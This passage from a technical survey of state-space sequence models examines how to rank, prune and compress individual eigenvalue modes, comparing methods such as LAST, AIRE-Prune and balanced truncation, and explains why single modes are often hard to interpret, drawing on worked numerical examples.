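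Other tasks seem to need a longer history. Bar-David and colleagues limited how many steps back the training signal could travel in their robot-control models, and performance fell as they lowered the limit. This experiment is less direct than shortening the kernel because it restricts what the network can learn from its past, not the kernel's length. Still, both methods measure an effect on performance, which a spectrum can only suggest.

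### From a kernel back to its modes

Most of these findings concern whole kernels, each the sum of many modes, as in the two studies of source code and the experiments on images. Rickenbach and colleagues examined individual eigenvalues but not their residues, so their analysis gives a mode that hardly affects the output as much weight as one that dominates it. Solozabal and colleagues came closest to combining the two approaches. They plotted the eigenvalues of models trained on pixel sequences and coloured each by the largest amplification it can produce, which can also be used to rank modes.

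The image kernels show why the distinction matters. A single mode with a period of 32 steps contributes a smooth, decaying wave. A narrow peak at lag 32 requires many modes that add up at that lag and cancel between peaks, as in the delay task described earlier. S4D-Lin starts with such a set in any channel where Δ is 1/16, and only the modes together have the shape of the local filter. They all have a time constant of 32 steps, so if their residues are equal, the peaks shrink to 37% after one row and 14% after two.

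A kernel can even have a dominant frequency at which none of its modes oscillates. Take two modes with no oscillation at all, λ = 0.9 with a residue of 1 and λ = 0.5 with a residue of -5. Their kernel is

0.9^k - 5·0.5^k.

At frequency 0 the first mode contributes 10 and the second -10, so the response is zero. As frequency increases, the response rises to a maximum of about 7.3 at 0.044 cycles per step, a period of 23 steps, then falls to 2.8 at the highest frequency. No mode has a period of 23 steps, though someone who looked only at the kernel's spectrum would expect one. The peak there depends on both modes, because removing either one moves it to frequency 0.

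## Ranking modes and removing the unimportant ones

A mode's importance depends on both its eigenvalue and its residue. Even a mode that fades within two steps can dominate the kernel if its residue is large, so researchers rank modes by scores that combine the two. They test a ranking by deleting the lowest-scoring modes from a trained network and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

Deleting a mode means removing its eigenvalue, input weights and output weights together, which control engineers call modal truncation. In a diagonal layer, this leaves the other modes unchanged, whereas deleting single weights can damage many modes. Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, compared deleting random weights with deleting random modes in S5 networks, removing similar numbers of parameters each way. Accuracy fell by an average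 of 59.9 percentage points when they deleted single weights and 29.5 points when they deleted whole modes.

### Peak gain and response energy

A mode's peak gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify an oscillating input. With one input and one output channel, this is |r|/(1-|λ|), the height of the peak in the mode's frequency response. With several channels, b is a list of input weights and c a list of output weights, and |c||b|, the product of their lengths, replaces |r|. Gwak and colleagues use the square,

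|c|²|b|²/(1-|λ|)²,

in their method, LAST. Whatever the input, the energy of the mode's output (the sum of its squared values) is at most this score times the energy of the input.

Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, rank modes by their total response to a single 1 instead. After k steps this response has magnitude |c||b||λ|^k, and the squares add up to

|c|²|b|²(1 + |λ|² + |λ|⁴ + …) = |c|²|b|²/(1-|λ|²).

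This energy score is also the mean square of the mode's output when the input is white noise with variance 1.

The two scores can rank the same modes in opposite orders:

| Mode | Peak-gain score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99, residue 0.1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.5, residue 1 | 4 | 1.33 |

Each score is right for a different kind of input. With a constant input of 1, the slow mode's output approaches 10 and the fast mode's approaches 2, so their squares approach 100 and 4. With white noise, the mean squared output is 0.50 for the slow mode and 1.33 for the fast mode, so the fast mode contributes more.

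The peak-gain score is (1+|λ|)/(1-|λ|) times the energy score. This factor is 3 when |λ| is 0.5, 199 at 0.99 and 1,999 at 0.999, so LAST favours slowly decaying modes much more strongly than the energy score does. Padhy and colleagues argue that peak gain is too cautious because real inputs rarely excite a mode at exactly its own frequency. That is plausible for slowly decaying modes that oscillate quickly, but less convincing for those that hardly oscillate, because pixel sequences behave much like a constant input, as Liu and Li found.

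The LRU's initial input scaling multiplies b by √(1-|λ|²), which cancels the denominator of the energy score. Before training, the energy ranking of its modes therefore depends only on the unscaled weights, not on the eigenvalues.

Both scores assume an infinitely long sequence, so they overrate very slow modes on short sequences. For example, a mode with |λ| = 0.9999 releases only about 19% of its response energy within 1,024 steps. Padhy and colleagues give the exact correction for T steps, a factor of 1-|λ|^(2T), but don't use it in their ranking.

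Each paper also derives a limit on the error from deleting several modes at once, and each makes a mistake. Gwak and colleagues add up the squared peak gains. Two identical modes, each with a peak gain of 1, have a joint gain of 2. Its square is 4, but the squared peak gains add up to only 2, so the limit can fail when the deleted modes reinforce each other. Padhy and colleagues correctly add the gains themselves, then rewrite the sum in terms of energies and claim that the result can be tighter. It can't be tighter, because every step of the rewriting either leaves the limit unchanged or increases it. These mistakes don't affect the scores of individual modes, although adding up energy scores is only approximate because it neglects interference between modes.

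### Comparing modes in different layers

Layers amplify their inputs by different amounts, so a raw score of 1 may be negligible in one layer and the largest score in another. To account for this, LAST and AIRE-Prune both sort each layer's modes from highest to lowest score, then divide each score by the sum of itself and all higher scores. The result is the mode's share of the layer's remaining total after all weaker modes are removed.

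Suppose one layer has scores of 100, 4 and 1, and another has 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The normalised scores are 1, 0.038 and 0.010 in the first layer and 1, 0.47 and 0.05 in the second. If we remove two of the six modes by raw score, both come from the second layer, and one of them is nearly as strong as that layer's strongest mode. Using normalised scores instead removes the two weakest modes of the first layer, which together make up less than 5% of that layer's total raw score.

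The strongest mode in every layer gets a normalised score of 1, so it is always among the last removed. Padhy and colleagues report that their method can delete entire layers, but under their formula this could happen only if a layer's energies were so small that the tiny constant they add to the denominator mattered.

### What the networks could lose

Gwak and colleagues tested LAST on S5 networks for ten tasks: the six in the Long Range Arena, spoken words, and three sets of images read as pixel sequences. They trained three networks per task, deleted the chosen modes in one go and did not retrain. At the same deletion ratios, averaging 33% of the modes, the rankings led to these average losses of accuracy:

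| Ranking | Loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Random | 29.5 |
| Weights times eigenvalue magnitude, same share from every layer | 22.0 |
| Weights times eigenvalue magnitude, across all layers | 17.5 |
| Peak gain, across all layers without normalisation | 7.5 |
| Peak gain, same share from every layer | 4.3 |
| LAST | 0.52 |

Multiplying the weights by |λ| barely distinguishes a mode with |λ| = 0.9 from one with |λ| = 0.999, while the factor used in peak gain, 1/(1-|λ|), is 100 times as large for the mode at 0.999. This helps explain why the peak-gain rankings do so much better.

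LAST's average loss of 0.52 points had to be below one, because Gwak and colleagues raised the share of modes removed in steps of 10% and, for each task, reported the highest share at which LAST lost less than one point. The 33% and the gaps to the other rankings are more informative, although this choice of share also favours LAST. Much of LAST's advantage came from a few tasks. On Pathfinder with 30% of the modes removed, LAST kept 94.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Removing the same share from every layer left 71.4%, with a deviation of 11.6 points, and the unnormalised ranking left 57.2%, close to guessing. On Text, Retrieval and Image, the unnormalised ranking was slightly better than LAST.

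In an S5 network trained on Path-X, the last two of six layers had low raw scores throughout. Ranking the modes without normalisation stripped these layers of modes, and average accuracy fell from 98.4% to 69.2% at a pruning ratio of 30%. LAST, which normalises the scores, kept more of the modes in these layers and reached 98.0%.

Padhy and colleagues report much higher ratios for S5. The next table gives accuracies in percent.

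| Task | Full network | Removed by LAST | Accuracy | Removed by AIRE-Prune | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 61.48 | 0% | 61.48 | 20% | 61.48 |
| Text | 88.88 | 60% | 88.52 | 80% | 88.24 |
| Retrieval | 91.20 | 50% | 90.42 | 50% | 90.11 |
| Image | 87.30 | 30% | 86.34 | 65% | 87.30 |
| Pathfinder | 95.15 | 30% | 94.45 | 80% | 95.15 |
| Path-X | 98.41 | 30% | 97.95 | 70% | 98.41 |
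| Spoken words | 96.43 | 20% | 96.31 | 45% | 96.40 |

In their main result, they removed an average of 60.8% of the modes across the six Long Range Arena tasks and lost an average of 0.29 points. They compare this with LAST's average over ten tasks, but the comparison is almost the same on those six, where LAST removed 33.3% of the modes and lost about half a point.

Four of the AIRE-Prune accuracies are a bigger concern, because they equal the full network's to the second decimal. On Pathfinder, deleting 80% of the modes would have changed the number of correct answers by fewer than two in 20,000 test images. Padhy and colleagues took the full network's accuracies and the LAST results from Gwak and colleagues, and give no spread across training runs. LAST and AIRE-Prune differ only in whether the denominator is (1-|λ|)² or 1-|λ|². Someone would need to apply both to the same trained networks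 to find out whether the energy score doubles the number of removable modes.

ListOps was the hardest task to prune. With LAST, deleting even 10% of an S5 network's modes caused a large loss in performance, and AIRE-Prune removed only 20%. These networks started with only 16 states per layer, compared with 128 to 384 for the other tasks, so they had fewer modes to spare. The result doesn't show that nested arithmetic inherently needs every mode.

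In S4D networks, LAST removed 25% of the modes on average over eight tasks, with a loss of 0.32 points. Removing the same share of modes from every layer was almost as good, with a loss of 0.39 points. No modes could be removed on Image or Path-X. On Image, this was because the scores were too small for the computer to represent and compare. Padhy and colleagues later removed 40% of the modes on Image with a loss of 0.7 points. Gwak and colleagues suggest that S4D modes are generally harder to remove because each one serves a single channel, whereas all the channels of an S5 layer share its modes.

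LAST mostly removed modes that decay fast or oscillate at high frequencies. The preference for slow decay is built into the score, but neither score contains the angle θ, so the preference for low frequencies must come from the weights. One likely source is the conversion from continuous time, which multiplies the input weight by (e^(Δa) - 1)/a. With α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.01, this factor has a magnitude of about 0.01 at ω = 31 and 0.002 at ω = 1,000. Gwak and colleagues found trained frequencies above 1,000. Such modes are weak in the trained layer, but this may be due as much to how S5 parameterises its modes as to what the task requires.

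### Balanced truncation

Modal truncation can only keep or delete whole modes. Balanced truncation can also merge them. Take a layer with two modes, λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, both with input and output weights of 1, and reduce it to a single state. Modal truncation keeps the slower mode. Balanced truncation produces a new mode with λ = 0.866 and a residue of 1.94:

| Step | Original kernel | Modal truncation | Balanced truncation |
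|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Only in the tail, where the faster mode has already faded, is modal truncation closer.

The method uses two matrices called Gramians, in which a star means transposing and taking the complex conjugate:

P = BB* + A BB* A* + A² BB* (A*)² + …

Q = C*C + A* C*C A + (A*)² C*C A² + …

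The controllability Gramian P describes how strongly inputs drive each direction of the state. It is the covariance of the state when the input is white noise with variance 1. The observability Gramian Q describes how strongly each direction affects the output. If the input stops when the state is x, the output from then on has energy x*Qx.

The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. Each one measures how strongly a particular pattern of past inputs affects future outputs through the state. Unlike P and Q, they do not depend on the choice of coordinates. If the layer is stable, and inputs can reach every direction of the state and every direction can affect the outputs, then we can choose coordinates, called balanced, in which P and Q are the same diagonal matrix with the Hankel singular values on its diagonal. Balanced truncation switches to these coordinates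 and drops those with the smallest values. The difference between the original and reduced layers has a peak gain of at most twice the sum of the dropped values.

In the example, the Hankel singular values are 7.80 and 0.24. Dropping the second one guarantees an error of at most 0.48, and the actual error for a constant input is 0.44. Deleting the mode with λ = 0.8 instead causes an error of 5.

A single mode has Hankel singular value |c||b|/(1-|λ|²), and its peak gain is 1+|λ| times that, so ranking isolated modes by either measure gives similar results. Here the two modes have Hankel singular values of 5.26 and 2.78 when taken separately, so both look important. The combined system has values of 7.80 and 0.24, because the two modes respond so similarly that one state can reproduce nearly all of their joint response.

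The new eigenvalue, 0.866, belongs to neither of the original modes. Balanced coordinates are generally mixtures of modes, so keeping only some of the coordinates gives a smaller transition matrix with different eigenvalues. Someone who had already interpreted the original layer's modes would have to interpret the compressed layer's modes from scratch.

Both kinds of truncation can change the response to a constant input. *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (Forgione, Mejari and Piga, 2024) describes an alternative, singular perturbation, which preserves this response by replacing each removed state with its steady-state value. Removing the mode with λ = 0.8 this way adds 5 to D. The response to a constant input is then exactly right, but the kernel's first entry becomes 6 instead of 2.

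### Compressing a layer while it trains

Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, apply balanced truncation to LRUs during training. They compute the Gramians of each layer, keep just enough balanced coordinates to retain a chosen share of the total of the Hankel singular values, and diagonalise the smaller matrix so that the layer is again a set of modes. On most tasks they attempt this four times during the first 10% of training. For a diagonal layer, the Gramians need no infinite sums, since each entry of P is the matching entry of BB* divided by 1 - λ_i λ_j*. (The printed formula omits the conjugate on λ_j, which complex modes require.)

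Truncating so early is safe only if directions that are weak at that point stay weak. Chahine and colleagues prove that a small change to the weights changes the Hankel singular values only slightly, but a value could still rise gradually over thousands of steps. Their evidence that weak directions stay weak is empirical. In the networks they tracked, the order of the values settled early and then changed little.

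The comparison that matters is with networks that have the smaller size from the start. The accuracies are averages over the best three of five runs:

| Task | Full size | Reduced size | Shrunk during training | Small from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images (CIFAR-10) | 86.5% (384 states) | 57 | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Colour images (CIFAR-10) | 86.5% (384 states) | 93 | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 97.3% (256 states) | 13 | 95.9% | 92.6% |
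| ListOps | 49.7% (256 states) | 82 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Film reviews | 84.7% (192 states) | 95 | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| Pathfinder | 98.3% (256 states) | 35 | 96.6% | 97.3% |

On images and digits, networks that started large and were then shrunk did better than networks that were small from the start. On CIFAR-10, shrinking to 93 states also made training 1.5 times as fast as at full size. On film reviews, Pathfinder and document retrieval, networks that were small from the start did about as well as the shrunk ones or slightly better. On ListOps, the shrunk networks' advantage disappeared at several larger sizes.

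Chahine and colleagues tested on handwritten digits whether the Hankel ranking itself matters. They shrank networks from 256 to 32 states in four steps and averaged the results over ten runs. When they removed the lowest-ranked states, accuracy stayed close to that of the full-size network. When they removed random states, accuracy fell and only partly recovered. When they removed the highest-ranked states, accuracy collapsed and did not recover during the remaining 90% of training.

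Training can also make a layer easier to truncate. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, add a penalty on the sum of the Hankel singular values, which pushes most of them towards zero. On the Long Range Arena, their layers were up to 10 times more compressible than standard ones while accuracy remained high. When Chahine and colleagues tried such a penalty on handwritten digits, training took about 16 times as long, and accuracy before any truncation was 95.9%, compared with 97.3% without the penalty.

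Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference*, build layers from up to 32 fixed filters and train them with only the first k filters switched on, choosing k at random. The trained network can then run with only its first few filters. Without this training, removing the later filters degraded the network sharply, because information was spread across all of them. How much can be removed from a network therefore depends on its training as well as the task.

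### When importance changes with the input

LAST and AIRE-Prune compute their scores from the weights alone. In Mamba, the input and output weights depend on the current token, so the strength of each mode varies from text to text. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured the output of every mode in trained Mamba models and then kept half of the modes. The full 130-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.4. Keeping a fixed set of modes, chosen by their measured energy on sample texts, raised it to 14.2. Choosing the modes with a ranking adapted from LAST raised it to 25.8.

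Choosing the modes separately for each passage, using energies measured on that passage, gave 11.8, which is better than the full model. This method is not usable, because the choice depends on the words the model is supposed to predict. When Bhattacharya chose the modes from the first half of each passage and tested on the second, only about a quarter of the gain over the fixed set remained. Still, the results show that no fixed ranking fits all texts. Slow modes moved in and out of the top half most often.

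The ranking varied mainly because the input weights depended on the input. Fixing these weights at their average made the ranking nearly constant. The layers in this report have fixed weights, so the ranking of their modes should vary less. But a mode's output still depends on whether the input contains its frequency, and a score computed only from weights cannot account for that.

Importance also depends on what one measures. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) applies a form of balanced truncation to Mamba-2, estimating the Gramians from sample text. All coordinates of a Mamba-2 head decay at the same rate, so rotating them leaves the recurrence unchanged and the original axes have no special status. Halving the state this way raised perplexity by an average of 0.3 across five models, compared with 1.6 for GHOST,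 which deletes individual coordinates.

Another test was whether the models could recall a five-digit number from earlier in a text. In the smallest model, two ways of distributing the same total state size over the layers differed by 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall. The direction with the most energy in a typical head mainly held a running average of what the model had written to the state. The information needed for recall was in weaker directions, concentrated in a few layers. Ranking directions by their energy in the state can therefore put the ones needed for recall near the bottom.

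### What deletion reveals about a mode

Deleting modes, unlike reading their spectra, tests their importance causally. If a network classifies Path-X images just as well without some of its modes, an explanation of its performance doesn't have to include them. An S5 network for Path-X has 768 conjugate pairs of modes in six layers. Removing 30% leaves about 540 pairs to explain, and removing 70%, as Padhy and colleagues report, leaves about 230.

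Removing modes one at a time can make two modes with the same function each look useless, because the network still has the other. Removing both may be harmful. When removing a mode does lower accuracy, some of the loss may come from later layers receiving altered signals they weren't trained on, rather than from missing information. Brief retraining would help separate these two causes.

Even a reliable ranking doesn't show what each mode contributes. LAST and AIRE-Prune both give identical scores to modes with λ = 0.99 and λ = 0.99·exp(1.131i) when their weights are equal, although the first mode follows slow trends and the second responds to oscillations with a period of 5.6 steps.

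## Judging whether a single mode can be interpreted

Suppose someone reports that a mode in a trained network tracks a 12-step rhythm. This report bundles three claims:

- The mode has a definite time course: after a single input, it decays and turns at fixed rates.
- The mode contributes separately to the output, so we can study it without the other modes.
- The mode stands for something in the data, such as a rhythm in speech or the width of an image row.

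The claim about the time course always holds in a time-invariant layer. The other two hold in some networks and fail in others.

### A definite time course

Over k steps, an input's contribution to mode n is multiplied by exactly λ_n^k, regardless of the state and the other inputs. If the layer started out dense, interpreting a mode also requires the eigenvectors to be well conditioned.

The formula describes how much of one input remains, not how the mode's value changes over time. If a mode with λ = 0.99 receives a new random number at every step, its value keeps fluctuating and never fades. The fixed time course of each input's effect also holds only up to the next nonlinear block.

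### Modes that cancel

Two modes with λ = 0.90 and λ = 0.91 and residues of 1 and -1 have the combined kernel 0.90^k - 0.91^k. Each mode starts at magnitude 1, but the kernel never exceeds 0.041 in magnitude. The response energies of the two modes are 5.26 and 5.82, while the energy of the kernel is only 0.03.

To see where the energy goes, write the kernel before taking the real part as h_k = Σ r_i λ_i^k. Its squared magnitude is a double sum over pairs of modes:

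|h_k|² = Σ_i Σ_j r_i r_j* (λ_i λ_j*)^k,

where the star means the complex conjugate. Adding up all steps turns each pair into a geometric series, so the total energy is

Σ_i Σ_j r_i r_j*/(1 - λ_i λ_j*).

The terms with i = j are the energies of the individual modes, |r_i|²/(1 - |λ_i|²). The rest are cross terms. Each pair of modes contributes two, one for each order, which sum to twice the real part of r_i r_j*/(1 - λ_i λ_j*). In the example this sum is -2/(1 - 0.819) = -11.05, which cancels nearly all of the individual energies, 5.26 + 5.82 = 11.08.

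If the layer keeps only the real part, each mode also interferes with the complex conjugates of the others. The energy is then half the sum above plus half the real part of the same sum with r_j and λ_j in place of r_j* and λ_j*. The second term matters mainly for modes that hardly oscillate.

The size of a cross term relative to the energies of the two modes depends only on their eigenvalues. Call it their overlap:

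√((1 - |λ_i|²)(1 - |λ_j|²))/|1 - λ_i λ_j*|.

It is 1 for identical eigenvalues and close to 0 for modes that hardly interfere.

| Eigenvalues | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.91 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.19 |
| Magnitude 0.99, angles 0.02 radians apart | 0.71 |
| Magnitude 0.99, angles 0.2 radians apart | 0.10 |
| Magnitude 0.99, angles 1 radian apart | 0.02 |

Frequency separates slow modes far better than decay does. Two modes that don't oscillate still overlap by 0.19 when one lasts 100 times as long as the other. In S4D-Lin, neighbouring modes start with an overlap of about 0.30 for any small Δ, so their contributions aren't fully separate even before training.

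If two modes overlap by 0.1, the cross terms change the total energy by at most 10%. But if all pairs among 32 modes overlap by 0.1, the cross terms could add up to as much as 3.1 times the sum of the individual energies. Computing the whole double sum is therefore safer than checking each pair separately.

In a layer with several channels, the cross term also contains the inner products of the two modes' input weights and of their output weights, so two modes with similar eigenvalues don't interfere in the total energy if they write to perpendicular directions. But they can still interfere in a later unit that reads from both directions.

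The formula assumes that the input is either a single 1 or white noise. If the input is instead a pure sine wave, every mode eventually oscillates at the wave's frequency, so any two modes can reinforce or cancel each other, however different their eigenvalues are. For a network trained on real data, one should also record the modes' outputs on that data and compute their correlations.

Cancelling pairs can arise without anyone designing them. In *A universal rank-order transform to extract signals from noisy data* (2019), a standard least-squares method fits two decaying exponentials to noisy data. The fitted curve is fairly good, but its two coefficients are badly wrong and have opposite signs. Ordinary training does not penalise such a pair either, as long as the sum of the two modes is useful.

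### Lanczos's exponentials

In a 1956 textbook, the mathematician Cornelius Lanczos showed how poorly a decaying curve determines the exponentials in it. The curve was

0.0951·e^(-t) + 0.8607·e^(-3t) + 1.5576·e^(-5t).

Varah (1982), in *On Fitting Exponentials by Nonlinear Least Squares*, sampled it at 33 points, 0.1 apart, and fitted only two exponentials. The best fit had rates of about 1.52 and 4.47, neither of which is in the original. If each sample is one step, the curves are the kernels of two layers. One has modes with time constants of 10, 3.3 and 2 steps, and the other has modes with time constants of 6.6 and 2.2 steps:

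| Step | Three modes | Two modes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.513 | 2.512 |
| 1 | 1.668 | 1.671 |
| 2 | 1.123 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 0.378 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The two layers' kernels differ by at most about 0.003, but interpreting the slowest mode would give a memory of 10 steps in one layer and 6.6 steps in the other.

Varah also found that with errors of 0.001 in the data, rates of 1.27 and 4.33 fit acceptably, and so did 1.8 and 4.6. With coefficients of 0.14, -0.70 and 0.70 instead, almost any pair of rates between 0.1 and 10 fit about equally well. The modes cancel because the coefficients have mixed signs, so little signal is left to tell the rates apart. He concluded that numerical results with two exponentials are dubious and "those with three or more are almost certainly meaningless".

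That is too pessimistic for very precise data. The documentation of the statistics program Stata includes a fit to 24 six-digit values of Lanczos's curve, which gives rates of 1.006, 3.008 and 5.003. *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the rates and amplitudes are unique if the noise is small enough, but the required noise level can be hard to reach.

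In *Stabilization of parameter estimates from multiexponential decay through extension into higher dimensions*, Bi, Fishbein and colleagues (2022) give an example from magnetic resonance imaging of two decay curves that start near 1 and stay within about 0.02 of each other, though one has time constants of 20 and 150 and the other 40 and 163. They show that measuring a second decay property of the same material makes the fit much more stable, even after allowing for the extra measurements. The channels of an LRU or S5 layer may help in a similar way, because the kernels for all pairs of channels share the same eigenvalues but have different residues. Nobody seems to have tested this on trained layers.

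We can compute a trained layer's eigenvalues from its weights, but Lanczos's example casts doubt on whether the data determined them. Training rewards a useful kernel, and an accuracy of 90% doesn't determine the kernel to six digits. Two training runs can therefore learn nearly the same kernel with different modes, and then no individual mode in one run has a counterpart in the other.

Shin, Lu and Zavala (2020), in *Unifying Theorems for Subspace Identification and Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, recall that output data determine a linear model's hidden state only up to a change of coordinates. The choice of coordinates affects only the numbering of the modes and the sizes of their separate input and output weights, not the eigenvalues or residues. A comparison of two runs should start with the kernels, then move to the summed contributions of groups of overlapping modes, and finally to single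 eigenvalues.

### Data from known dynamics

The best evidence that a mode can stand for something comes from data whose true modes are known. In *Individualized Dosing Dynamics via Neural Eigen Decomposition*, Belogolovsky, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) built a model that predicts drug effects and directly learns the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a continuous-time linear system. They tested it on three simulated processes. Each process had two variables, but the model could observe only one of them. It had 200 trajectories for each process, with 5 to 20 observations.

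| Process | True eigenvalues | Learned eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillation | -0.75 ± 1.98i | -0.77 ± 1.98i |
| Pure decay | -1.31 and -0.19 | -0.70 and -0.19 |
| Undamped oscillation | ± 1.73i | -0.03 ± 0.83i |

(They give the last true value as 1.71, but their matrix has eigenvalues ±i√3.)

The model got the type of behaviour right each time. This type was chosen by training one version with real eigenvalues and one with complex eigenvalues, then keeping whichever predicted held-out data better. The learned values were less accurate: the faster decay was off by almost half, and the period of the undamped oscillation was 7.6 time units instead of 3.6. The learned eigenvalues varied little between trajectories, with standard deviations below 0.1, so a consistent estimate can still be wrong by a factor of two.

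Belogolovsky and colleagues suggest that the hidden variable may make the description ambiguous. A change of hidden coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave the eigenvalues unchanged. Because the observations were sparse, several sets of eigenvalues may also have fit them.

In *Learning dynamical systems*, Novelli (2022) simulated a chain of five quantum spins that gradually lose coherence to their environment, and fitted a linear operator that advances the state by one step. Of the operator's 19 eigenvalues, 16 had decay rates between 0.018 and 0.021. Novelli calls these rates "quite close" to the 0.01 set in the simulation, though they are about double.

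The doubling has a physical explanation. The simulation starts with one flipped spin, and the flip can move along the chain. A coherence between two possible positions of the flip involves two spins, and each contributes a decay rate of 0.01, so the expected rate is 0.02 before the interaction between the spins shifts it somewhat. The operator had learned plausible rates, but the comparison used the rate for a single spin. Interpreting even a correctly recovered mode requires a correct theory of the data.

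The operator also learned an eigenvalue of 0.9985 for a quantity that never actually decays. The quantity associated with this eigenvalue had the symmetry that physics predicts, but the eigenvalue corresponds to a time constant of 666 steps instead of infinity.

Both studies fitted a linear model directly to data from linear dynamics. A layer can do well on other data without learning the modes of that data. In *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, Ng and Kutz (2026) study when a recurrence with a single state preserves the information in its input. They build on Takens's theorem, which states that under mild conditions, a long enough list of successive measurements determines the full state of a deterministic system. They prove that if a list of successive inputs determines the system's state, so does the list of the layer's successive states, whatever the eigenvalue.

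Subtracting λx_(k-1) from x_k gives back the input. In the earlier example, λ was 0.5 and the states were 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125. Subtracting half of each state from the next gives the inputs 2, 3 and 4. The inputs could be recovered just as well with an eigenvalue of 0.7. Eigenvalues inside the unit circle make this recovery less sensitive to errors, but among them, those that match the data's frequencies have no particular advantage. A network that predicts a 12-step rhythm well may therefore contain no mode with a period of 12 steps.

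### Mixed inputs and new frequencies

In a deep network, a mode rarely receives a signal that a person could name. Orvieto and colleagues' largest LRU, which processes pixel sequences, has six layers, each with 512 channels and 384 modes. Each mode receives a weighted sum of all 512 channels, and each output channel is a weighted sum of all 384 modes. A nonlinear block then mixes the channels before the next layer.

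A mode's eigenvalue describes when an input matters, and its 512 input weights describe what that input is. In the first layer, it may be possible to trace these weights back to colours or tokens, but in later layers they refer to channels that themselves need interpreting.

The nonlinear blocks also change frequencies. Orvieto and colleagues prove this for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it is the same as multiplying the signal by a second signal that is 1 where the first is positive and 0 elsewhere. This multiplication combines each frequency in one signal with each frequency in the other, which spreads the original frequency over many new ones.

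For a cosine with amplitude 1 and a period of 12 steps, the result contains these components:

| Period (steps) | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.311 |
| 12 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.022 |

For interpretation, the constant matters at least as much as the higher frequencies, which Orvieto and colleagues emphasise. Suppose the next layer has a mode with λ = 0.99, no oscillation and an input weight of 1. The constant drives this mode to about 31, and doubling the rhythm's strength raises that to 62. The mode therefore measures the strength of a 12-step rhythm in this network, although judged by its eigenvalue alone it is a slow average.

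Gated blocks, which multiply signals together, have a similar effect. The product of two oscillations with periods of 10 and 12 steps contains oscillations with periods of 60 and about 5.5 steps. A mode in the next layer with a period of 60 steps might therefore respond when both of the original oscillations are present, even if nothing in the data repeats every 60 steps.

### Recurrence features in nonlinear networks

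In *ParaRNN*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to extend the interpretation of modes to nonlinear recurrent networks. They use the real Jordan form, a block-diagonal form that exists even for matrices without a full set of eigenvectors. Each block is labelled R for a real eigenvalue or C for a conjugate pair, followed by the number of times the eigenvalue repeats. They call the behaviour of each block a recurrence feature. In a linear layer, R-1 is a plain decay and C-1 is a decaying oscillation, so these features are ordinary modes in real form.

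ParaRNN consists of many small nonlinear recurrent networks that run side by side, usually with two hidden numbers each. Its output is exactly the sum of their contributions, followed by whatever aggregation the designer chooses. This makes it easier to examine than an ordinary recurrent network, without losing accuracy. It scored 93.9% on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, while an ordinary network of the same hidden size scored 90.3%.

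Interpreting the blocks inside each small network is less reliable. Moving a change of coordinates past the nonlinear function requires treating σ(Px) as Pσ(x), which is exact only for linear functions. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the nonlinearity can speed up forgetting or reset the memory. With tanh, the effect of the old state on the new one is λ times the slope of tanh at its input. At an input of 0 the slope is 1, so λ = 0.99 gives a time constant of 99.5 steps. At an input of 1 the slope is 0.42, and the time constant would be 1.1 steps if the input stayed there.

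Small changes to the matrix can also change the feature types. In one simulation, Cai and colleagues generated data from a network with only R-4 and C-2 features and trained another network on it. The learned matrix moved closer to the true one, but its features were mostly R-1 and C-1. Training almost never produces exactly repeated eigenvalues, for the same reason that random matrices almost never have them. Instead, a repeated eigenvalue splits into several similar ones, whose modes can nearly cancel, as in the earlier 2×2 example.

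Oscillating (C-1) features dominate before training, so their prevalence in trained networks does not show that the data are periodic. Cai and colleagues prove that a random matrix with independent normal entries almost never has only real eigenvalues. A 128 × 128 matrix of this kind has fewer than ten real eigenvalues on average.

They also argue that the LRU loses periodic patterns by discarding imaginary parts. This is wrong because the real part of rλ^k is a decaying oscillation, and their theorem applies to diagonal matrices with real entries, not complex ones.

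Another of their simulations, which used a random true matrix, was more encouraging. The training data contained 50,000 sequences, each with all 128 final hidden values plus a little noise. From three very different starting matrices, the distributions of eigenvalue magnitudes and angles approached the true ones. Training can thus recover eigenvalues even in a nonlinear network if the data contain nearly complete information about its final state, but an image label contains far less.

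### How far to trust a single mode

Single modes have three properties that help with interpretation and that few other parts of a neural network share. We can calculate a mode's response to an input exactly, without an experiment. Its eigenvalue and residue don't depend on the coordinates chosen for the state. Removing it leaves every other mode in the layer unchanged. When the data are close to linear and the frequencies are well separated, these properties have been enough to find meaningful modes, as in the spin chain and in the S4D network that Shikder and colleagues trained on noisy waves.

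Sceptics can reply that training never rewards a mode for what it does alone, because the next block receives only sums of modes. Many sets of modes give almost the same sum, so an exact description of one mode may only describe behaviour that happened to arise from the parameters' starting values. In deeper layers, a mode's frequency also no longer corresponds to a frequency in the data.

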